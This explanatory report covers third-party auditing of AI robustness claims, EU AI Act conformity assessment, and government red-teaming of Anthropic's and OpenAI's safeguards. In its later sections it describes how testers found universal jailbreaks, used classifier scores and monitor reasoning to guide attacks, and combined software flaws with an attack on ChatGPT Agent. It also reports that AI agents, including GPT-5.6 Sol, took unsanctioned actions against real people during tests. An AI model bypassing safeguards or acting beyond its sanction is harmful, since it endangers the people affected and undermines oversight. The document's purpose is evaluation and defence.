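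A sample of 400 is less decisive if a contract requires 90% and the developer reported 91% only as evidence that it met that requirement. The upper end of the range, before rounding, is 90.3%, which is below the reported figure but above the required one. The auditor can therefore reject the 91% with more confidence than it can say the classifier falls short of 90%. If the auditor re-ran 1,000 pictures and again found 87%, the range would narrow to about 85% to 89%, clearly below both figures.

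If the re-run had confirmed 91%, it would have shown only that the developer reported the result of this attack correctly, not that the attack was strong.

### Test runs that the log leaves out

Suppose the 91% is accurate, but the developer ran three attacks and supplied only the log of the first. The classifier scored 91% under the first attack, 78% under the second and 55% under the third. The auditor draws its 400 pictures, finds about 364 correct and confirms the 91%. Re-running all 10,000 pictures wouldn't reveal the lower scores either, because the other two runs aren't in the log.

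Financial auditors face the same problem with debts that a client hasn't recorded. Checking entries in the client's books can't reveal these debts, so the auditor starts from evidence outside the books, such as suppliers' statements or payments made after year-end, and checks whether the books include each debt. An auditor of an AI model could start from the cloud provider's bill for running the tests, pick jobs from it, and ask the developer for the record of each.

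How well this check works depends on how much the developer left out. Suppose the bill lists 2,000 computing jobs and the auditor picks 30 at random. If a tenth of the jobs have no record, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the developer withheld only the two bad attack runs, the chance is about 3%. Because random picking is a poor way to find a few damaging runs, the auditor would do better to look at every large job from the weeks around the reported test, and to get the bill directly from the cloud company. Even then, the auditor would miss a run on the developer's own computers.

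The auditor should also ask for a signed statement that the developer has disclosed every robustness test of the audited version. ISA 580's limit applies here, since the statement can't prove that the disclosure is complete. But a developer who hides a test would have to sign a false statement, which is a bigger step than omitting a file. The declared-scope rule that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose would put a similar disclosure in the test record.

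A practitioner who chooses and runs its own attacks, as in a direct engagement, depends much less on the developer's list. It may still want the list, because the developer's failed tests show where to attack first.

### The Carnegie Mellon prototype

Robustness tests can miss problems in how a company works, and certificates can miss problems in the model. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a prototype that examines both. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University, designed it for AI systems in general and not specifically for robustness. It has four parts:

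- a matrix that lists who should be involved, and how, at each stage of a system's life
- interview questions for everyone concerned, from the organisation's leaders and developers to end users and affected communities
- a maturity matrix, which is a rubric for grading both the process and its results against best practice
- a report template that borrows from business accounting and includes recommendations for improvement

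Developers have to answer questions about how they carried out their responsibilities, and the assessor analyses material such as data, models and experimental results. The interviews could help reveal omitted test runs if the assessor asked several engineers separately which tests they had run and compared their answers with the logs.

Kim and colleagues rely on what they call a widely accepted premise, that design and governance shape how a system later behaves. They don't try to show that a good process causes good results, and say that a rigorous test would need long studies across many fields. A customer relies on the same premise when treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a sign that the product works well.

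Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems in use, one that tags business documents in a large private company and one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, can be used by different kinds of organisations, and finds problems specific to each system. They also found that future versions must be more flexible and that the timing of the assessment needs attention.

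This evidence is thin, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They carried out both pilots themselves, so nobody knows whether another assessor would reach the same grades. They define effectiveness as how far one can show that using the framework causes effects such as the diagnosis of problems, and two pilots and six opinions can't show much of that. They accept that a one-off review might find similar problems, and say that the main benefit of a standard framework is consistent, comparable assessments. To test this, two teams would have to assess the same system independently.

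The prototype also uses familiar terms in unusual ways. Kim and colleagues count an assessor as a third party if it is outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so another department of the same company could qualify. They describe audits as mostly retrospective and punitive, and assurance as continuous and constructive, whereas accountants treat an audit as one kind of assurance engagement. The constructive approach also creates a conflict of interest when an assessor recommends a safeguard during development and later grades the finished system, because it is then partly grading its own advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from consultancy to prevent this conflict.

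## The EU AI Act: the provider's technical file and the notified body's right to test

AIC4 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are voluntary. The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep evidence of robustness and have it assessed, although for many systems the provider does the assessment itself. A provider is a company that develops a system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

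The Act uses two lists to define high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and biometrics. Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside assessment.

### The dates now in force

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates don't depend on when technical standards appear.

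Systems already on sale by then will mostly be exempt. For example, a company that sells the first unit of a face-identification system in November 2027 can keep selling that type and model without an assessment under the Act until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining the model on new pictures counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

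### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout its life. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods but sets no figures, so for now each provider has to decide what level is appropriate and defend its choice.

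Under Article 15, a robust system is as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. Systems that keep learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect its later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can shift the data away from what the model learned. For example, a lender's model that rejects everyone from one district will never receive the repayment records that could correct it.

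The Act covers deliberate attacks under its cybersecurity requirements, which therefore include most of what researchers call adversarial robustness. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

This classification matters because a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products, now counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only to the requirements that the manufacturer's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers. An assessor should check whether the evidence behind the declaration includes attacks on the model as well as on the software around it. A company can encrypt its connections and patch its servers promptly but still sell a classifier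 that loses all its accuracy under small pixel changes.

Article 15 also requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13, which covers those instructions, requires them to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A customer should therefore receive some figures, but the evidence behind them goes into a separate file.

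### The technical file

Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting these requirements. Under Article 11, the provider must write technical documentation before the system is sold and keep that documentation current. The documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess this. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state designates to make such assessments.

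*Annex IV* lists the minimum contents. Several items bear on robustness:

- the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions
- the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and why the performance metrics suit this system
- the testing procedures and the main characteristics of the test data
- test logs, and all test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign
- the computing resources that went into developing, training and testing the system

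The requirement to include "all test reports" helps prevent omissions that an assessor can't detect by re-running a logged test. If a provider wrote reports on three attacks, it must include all three, not just the one with the best result. The provider could still hide bad results by never writing them up, so the assessor can also check the computing figures. If the file gives 5,000 processor-hours for testing and the logs account for only 2,000, the assessor can ask how the other 3,000 were used. Both figures come from the provider, so a careful assessor would also want the cloud company's bill.

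Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for the technical file, which notified bodies must accept. The form changes how they present the evidence, but Article 15 still requires the same level of robustness.

Many providers build on another company's model and can't document that model's weaknesses alone. Article 25 requires a written agreement under which the supplier gives the provider the information and technical access needed to comply. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. If a customer turns a system into a high-risk one and so becomes its new provider, the original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The Omnibus made breaches of these duties subject to fines. Respondents to Owotogbe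 and colleagues' survey had identified the same gap and asked for a requirement on external components.

### A recruitment tool that its provider assesses

A robustness claim for a tool that ranks job applications might be that a candidate's rank moves by no more than five places out of 100 when someone reformats the CV or adds ordinary spelling mistakes. Annex III covers recruitment, but only biometric systems in that annex can currently require a notified body, so the provider assesses its own tool.

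*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets Article 17 and to use its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, including Article 15. The provider must also verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the AI system after sale match the documentation. If satisfied, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

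None of these steps requires a new test. The engineer who ran the CV test could also read and approve the report. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor, this is grade 0, or grade 1 if a separate team does the review.

A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products already on sale, may still examine the tool later. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that affected people can complain to this authority. But complaints are a poor way to find robustness failures, because a rejected applicant rarely knows that a changed font moved them down forty places.

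If a company builds an AI tool on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the tool, rather than a national authority. The Office can order access to the system, enter business premises, question staff and appoint independent auditors. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company refuses to submit to an investigation. The auditors it appoints are not beholden to the provider, but they become involved only if the Office decides to investigate.

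### A face-identification system that goes to a notified body

The technical file for a system that matches faces in recorded airport video against a watchlist might report 91% robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, the standard attack that follows a model's gradients. According to the German technology association VDE, a notified body must assess biometric systems when relevant harmonised standards or common specifications aren't available.

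The provider chooses the notified body and declares in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another. This makes it harder to try several assessors until one says yes, though the provider can still start with the one it expects to be lenient. The body first examines the quality management system and the technical file. *Annex VII* then sets a condition for each further power:

| What the notified body may do | When |
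|---|---|
| See the full training, validation and test datasets, remotely where appropriate | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
| Make the provider supply more evidence or run more tests | When it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Run its own tests | When the provider's tests don't satisfy it; it must then test the system directly, "as appropriate" |
| Reach the trained model, including relevant parameters | When necessary, on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient |
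| Test a certified system again | During periodic audits |

A notified body that accepts the provider's test reports can therefore issue a certificate without repeating any of the tests. Whether it runs its own tests depends on how readily its staff find fault with the reports. A specialist might object that the attack used too few steps, or that its loss function can make it stall when the classifier is very confident. A generalist might accept the same report because it is dated and signed.

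Annex VII puts access to the model last, an order that suits checks for ordinary faults better than checks for attacks. To check how the system handles motion blur, the notified body needs only suitable video and a way to submit it. To check the 91% figure, it will probably need the model's gradients, since a black-box attack alone missed most of the overstated figures in Croce and Hein's re-tests.

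This obstacle is limited because the notified body can first require the provider to run a stronger attack and hand over the altered pictures and the results. The body can then submit those pictures to the system without needing the weights. If the provider reports that the attack failed, the body has to trust that the provider ran it properly or make a reasoned request for the model, in which it could argue that no black-box test can settle the matter. How notified bodies will interpret "all other reasonable means" is unknown, since the procedure isn't yet compulsory for anyone.

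If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions and any conditions. If the system fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. The body also runs periodic audits, mainly to check that the provider still follows its quality system. It gives the audit report to the provider, and Annex VII doesn't require anyone to publish it.

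The Omnibus also uses a list of codes to limit which bodies can do this work. A body assessing the airport system would need the code for remote biometric identification, and probably the one for AI that processes images and video. In principle, this keeps a laboratory with expertise only in speech recognition from certifying a face-matching system.

For systems that the AI Office supervises and that need outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the tests and delegates them to a notified body, but the provider pays the body directly. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade only when someone other than the auditee appoints and pays the auditor, so this arrangement would fall just short of it.

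Annex I products are subject to their own product laws, but Annex VII's rules on datasets, further tests and model access also apply. Notified bodies that already assess those products may also check the AI requirements if their existing approval shows enough competence and independence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. A manufacturer allowed to assess its own product under the product law may still do so only if it applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

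### Harmonised standards and the burden of proof

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Without a standard, the provider of the face matcher has to describe its own solution in detail and persuade the assessor that 91% accuracy under its chosen attack is appropriate. If a future standard prescribes the attack, the limit on pixel changes and a pass mark of 85%, a provider that follows it and scores 91% can point to that result. An authority that still considers the system too fragile has to show why, for example by finding another attack that brings accuracy down to 30%.

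The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Meeting a standard for blur and poor lighting doesn't show that a system can handle altered pixels. A false test report doesn't earn the presumption, because the system never met the standard. The hardest case is a system that honestly passes an outdated test. If a standard used a fixed set of attacks, some systems would get the presumption even though an expert could still defeat them, as Tramèr and colleagues did with published defences. Standards bodies can take years to revise a text, so a good robustness standard would also require testers to try attacks designed for the particular system.

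No such standard was ready when the legislators postponed the rules. In July 2026 the European Union attributed the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the standards, which include separate drafts on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2), cybersecurity, and conformity assessment (prEN 18285). VDE expects prEN 18285 to set out the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence for each requirement, and the duties of provider and assessor. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, offers non-binding advice in its *Conformity assessment guideline*, which it plans to update as standards develop.

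The standards may reduce outside testing once they are available, because a biometric provider that applies them in full may choose self-assessment under Annex VI instead of assessment by a notified body. The airport system's provider could then assess the system itself, as the recruitment tool's provider does.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and notified bodies have no role under them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial tests.

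The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined. Signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests, and to giving those evaluators enough access, information and time. They also promise not to store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder for them to learn the test and prepare for it.

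A developer does not need external evaluators in two cases. One is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already been through the process. To show this, the developer compares the two models, partly on light benchmarks, where the new model must not score higher than the old one. The developer largely supplies these scores itself, so a misleading result could exempt the model from the external evaluation that might have exposed it. A benchmark can also miss a change in robustness, because two models with equal knowledge of chemistry may differ greatly in how easily a user can get around their refusals.

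In the other case, a developer starts looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. It may then go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable because there are few evaluators, but a developer could cause its own search to fail by offering little time or strict confidentiality terms. The AI Office would need to see the terms of the offer to tell whether this had happened.

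Following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect", but developers can use one to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the documents it requested don't show whether the developer complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Unlike a notified body, it doesn't need the developer to apply or pay for the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026.

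### The dispute over self-assessment

The case for letting providers assess themselves rests on cost, a shortage of assessors and the threat of punishment. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes more cosmetic than real. On that view, a compulsory outside test would add to the excess. In Recital 125 of the Act, the legislators limit outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers have done little of this work and the risks differ from those of ordinary products. Requiring a certificate for every recruitment tool would be harmful if nobody competent could issue one, because companies would either wait or buy certificates from assessors who can't tell a strong attack from a weak one.

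Critics object that most Annex III systems can reach the market without any outside testing. The academic re-tests partly support this objection, because many of the developers whose figures were too high had made honest mistakes. A provider that makes the same kind of mistake will find its own report convincing when it reviews the file under Annex VI, and it can't correct an error it doesn't know about, even under threat of a fine.

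Fines work better against deliberate falsehood. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, the maximum fine for breaching provider obligations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The maximum is lower for giving a notified body or authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. Eduverse lists it as €7.5 million or 1%. The same company could be fined up to €20 million for a misleading file, a third of the maximum for the fault concealed, though an authority that discovered both breaches could pursue both. For small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000 for selling a system that fails Article 15.

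How much these fines deter false files depends on how often authorities check. If authorities re-tested a random 2% of self-assessed systems each year, a system with a false file would have about a 10% chance of being re-tested within five years. If they re-tested 10% a year, the chance would be about 41%. Random re-tests would also catch honest mistakes, and would need far fewer assessors than certifying every system before sale. The Act lets authorities make these checks but doesn't set a minimum number.

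## Government testing of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards with data the companies supplied

Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that both began as AI Safety Institutes, have instead tested such models by agreement with the companies that make them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September 2025, describe this work.

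Nearly all the published detail of that work comes from these two posts, which the audited companies wrote themselves. UK AISI's short statement the next day, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but refers readers to the companies for the rest. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, does the same. The institutes were also there partly to help the companies. UK AISI says its work has two purposes: informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers strengthen their systems.

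### The claim that safeguards withstand misuse

Developers claim that someone determined to use a model for serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, won't get useful help from it. They train the model to refuse, run classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and ban accounts that keep trying. An input that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak.

The institutes mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without any redesign. These matter because severe harm usually takes many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a serious hacking operation needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it instead of being slowed by having to find a new one for each exchange.

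Image classifiers have a convenient threat model, a limit on how far each pixel may change. Text has no such limit, and OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. A checkable claim about a language model's robustness therefore has to be about the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, for example that a skilled team with ordinary access needs more than a stated number of hours. It also has to specify the model version and which safeguards were switched on.

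### What each company supplied

| Supplied to testers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Early versions of its classifiers | Non-public prototypes |
| Model versions | A range from unprotected to fully protected | "Helpful-only" versions with some safeguards removed |
| Documents | Safeguard design, internal reports, detailed content rules | Safeguard design, internal policy on biological misuse |
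| Known weaknesses | Documented vulnerabilities | None listed |
| View into the safeguards | Live classifier scores | The written reasoning of its monitoring models |
| Altered conditions | None listed | Some protections and account bans switched off |

OpenAI's column describes what it gave UK AISI. CAISI tested a different product. It got early access to that product and later attacked the released version.

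As in the academic re-tests, a successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. A jailbreak that works on the released product shows a weakness no matter who supplied the tools, while a report that testers found nothing is only reliable if the company gave them the right model, the right documents and enough time.

Unprotected versions let testers build an attack against the model without safeguards, then add the safeguards back one layer at a time. They also show what a full answer looks like. If the unprotected model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks and the jailbroken product solves 30%, the jailbreak bypasses the safeguards but loses most of the model's ability on those tasks. This comparison is only valid if the unprotected version is otherwise the same model as the product. Testers can check this roughly by giving both versions the same harmless problems. Signed hardware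 records would be better evidence, but neither company mentions using them.

Testing prototypes lets a company fix faults before customers receive the system. But the results apply only to the prototype tested, so any later change to the safeguards requires another test.

Documents and lists of known weaknesses help testers decide where to look, as Anthropic points out, but they can also steer testers towards problems the company already understands and away from those it has missed. Content rules also determine what counts as a failure, so if they permit a dangerous kind of answer, a tester who obtains one has nothing to report. One remedy is to have some testers start without the documents. Anthropic's public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, partly serve this purpose.

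Testers who can see a classifier's scores learn far more than an ordinary user does. Suppose the classifier scores each exchange from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score above 0.5. If one attempt scores 0.97 and the next scores 0.62, a user sees two identical refusals, but a tester who sees the scores knows that the second attempt came much closer to getting through. Researchers who re-tested academic defences got a similar advantage from gradients. Unlike a score, the reasoning from OpenAI's monitor can show why the monitor blocked something. Both the scores and the reasoning come from the company's own system, and a company could flatten or distort them. Testers can protect themselves by using this data only to search for attacks, then confirming any they find through an ordinary account.

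Switching off account bans lets testers continue after attempts that would normally get them banned, but the results then cover a system without one of its safeguards. OpenAI stresses that real attackers have neither this freedom nor the inside information, and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to reach. OpenAI is right that an attack would take longer under those conditions, but the flaws would still exist, and an attacker with more time or luck could still find them.

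### What the testers found

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to detect and block jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. In one case it redesigned the safeguards' architecture because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks. The testers also built automated tools that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

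UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. Several faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out unchecked. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed these faults.

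CAISI examined a different claim, that outsiders can't take over ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software for its user. It found two previously unknown flaws. Other protections initially seemed to make them harmless, and an auditor with expertise only in conventional software might have reported both as unusable. But CAISI got around those protections by combining the flaws with an attack on the AI itself. The combination worked about half the time and, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

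OpenAI also reports UK AISI's overall view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end of the most intensive period, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably get banned before finishing.

This last step is an inference, because the bans were off during testing, but the arithmetic is sound enough. If each attempt had a 2% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who needed 200 attempts would avoid a ban only about 1.8% of the time (0.98²⁰⁰). But a banned attacker may return under another name, so the protection also depends on how well OpenAI recognises returning users. Neither company's post describes a test of that.

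### UK AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards

In February 2025, UK AISI proposed a general method for this kind of evaluation, which it summarises in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer is responsible for all five steps of the method.

1. State the requirement. A usage rule such as "users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model". The developer should add which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
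2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a person who already has access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work. This can include attacks by experts, tests on fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at release.
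5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Outsiders have two main jobs. In the third step, they either gather evidence themselves or assess what the developer gathered. At the end, they review and criticise the written justification. UK AISI would also like developers to publish this justification, with redactions if necessary. Developers need not share commercially sensitive details of the safeguards with everyone involved.

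The method makes a developer's reasoning much easier to check, but the developer still sets the requirement and decides whether its safeguards meet it. An outside reviewer can object that six hours of resistance is too little for a model that could help with a serious attack, though the five steps don't require the developer to agree. UK AISI's later paper *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example that turns test results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

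*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies. It recommends that developers report how easily testers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. They should do this for each major form in which they offer the model, because its safeguards can be stronger on one platform than on another.

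### Tests from 2024 to late 2026

In November 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that in the institutes' joint test, publicly available jailbreaks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI added its own jailbreaks and also routinely got past the safeguards.

The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. This was real progress, but from a very low base, and every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

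| Model and date | Testers | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AISI | Six hours of expert work | One universal jailbreak, effective on every malicious hacking query supplied |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI | Often hours per jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Four private organisations | More than a month | All findings mitigated before launch |
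| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private organisations | Not stated | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria |

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the queries that UK AISI used to judge whether its jailbreak succeeded. The jailbreak worked on all of them, so OpenAI's choice of queries did not undermine the result, though it would have been a concern if the jailbreak had failed. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final set-up because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside campaigns. Those were known attacks, which are easier to stop than new ones.

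For GPT-5.6, UK AISI could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies, and the classifiers' decisions in real time. Some of its jailbreaks kept working throughout long hacking tasks and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The private organisations' findings were all mitigated, so a reader who saw only their result would get a much more favourable impression of the same product.

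OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows why fixing a known jailbreak is weak evidence that a model can resist others. OpenAI used over 700,000 processor-hours, equivalent to one Nvidia A100 chip running for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak let the model solve 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack at first succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further work it succeeded on none. That result covers only one attack, and UK AISI's experts were still finding others within hours.

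OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 80.6% of the hacking cases in a deliberately hard test set. Three harmful steps in a row would all escape notice less than 1% of the time if misses were independent, but they are not independent under a universal jailbreak, because whatever hides one step tends to hide the next.

Part of Astra's large apparent improvement is probably real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new training against jailbreaks. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that Astra's protected version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. That version allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for Sol.

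The comparison with UK AISI's earlier findings is weak, though. The safeguards section of the Astra card lists no test by UK AISI, which had succeeded in every round against GPT-5.6. The card says the private organisations received feedback on blocking decisions, but it doesn't mention the monitor's reasoning, which outside testers of GPT-5.6 could read. If the private organisations couldn't read it, their job was harder. A jailbreak counted only if it widened access to forbidden help without badly damaging the model's abilities. OpenAI's own testers, who had privileged access, found new jailbreaks that drew out help with developing attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" hacking capability, so an outside test with full access would have been most valuable for this release.

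OpenAI's internal scores also exaggerate Astra's advantage over earlier models. On a fixed set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0%, but the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models, which lowers those models' scores. OpenAI acknowledges this, and it took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in Astra's training.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of one model with and without the strictest safeguards, covers internal and external attacks on the hacking safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a hacking request, Anthropic sends it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Testers therefore need to know which model answered, or they could mistake a reply from Opus for evidence that a jailbreak had worked but reduced Fable's abilities. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical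 severity" jailbreak. Anthropic and partner organisations have drafted a scale for rating severity, which Anthropic calls an early version. Until outsiders agree on such a scale, Anthropic's finding doesn't show how many lesser jailbreaks exist or how serious they are.

### Giving outsiders deeper access safely

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluators need to do more than prompt a model and read its replies. The companies gave testers classifier scores and monitor reasoning, which provided a form of what the paper calls grey-box access, a limited view of a system's internals. Neither company's 2025 post mentions access to gradients, which researchers used to expose most of the overstated academic defences.

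Developers have good reasons for caution. Someone who stole an unprotected model and a list of its safeguards' weaknesses would have most of what a misuser needs. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises but consider this unfeasible for now. For remote work they combine technical protections with confidentiality agreements and want national bodies to accredit evaluators. They group the technical protections under five headings:

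- input privacy, which keeps the model's weights and the evaluator's tests secret from each other's owners
- output privacy, which limits what the results reveal about the model, for example by adding a little random noise
- input verification, which confirms that the evaluator is testing the right model
- output verification, which confirms that the results came from the agreed computation
- flow governance, which settles who must approve any release of information

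Protected hardware can serve several of these purposes at once. Other researchers have used it to test a model without revealing its weights. Input verification would also show whether an unprotected version matches the product.

Keeping attacks secret from the developer fits less well with how the institutes worked in 2025, when they reported attacks as they found them so that the companies could fix the flaws. Once a company has seen every attack, nobody can use those attacks to test whether a fix also stops ones the company hasn't seen. Testers could hold back a few variants until after the fix and then report them, though this would leave those flaws open a little longer.

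Testers also need to secure their own systems. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions in UK AISI's tests, and that UK AISI named a lack of explicit rules on internet use as a possible contributing cause. In October 2026 UK AISI described security changes to its testing environment and the work still to do. A developer deciding whether to give a tester an unprotected model can reasonably ask about the tester's security.

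### The objection to voluntary access

Critics of voluntary testing object that the developer decides when testers get access, what they may examine and what the public learns. The published cases partly support this objection. The institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a limited period before release and called their findings preliminary. OpenAI picked the queries for GPT-5.5 and launched GPT-5.6 while UK AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks. The public learned of both results from a paragraph in OpenAI's system card. The institutes can't reach the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor, because that grade requires enforceable access.

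Governments, like companies, can withhold results. UK AISI chose not to publish its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's biological capabilities, and a government may have security reasons for not publishing that are unrelated to the developer's interests.

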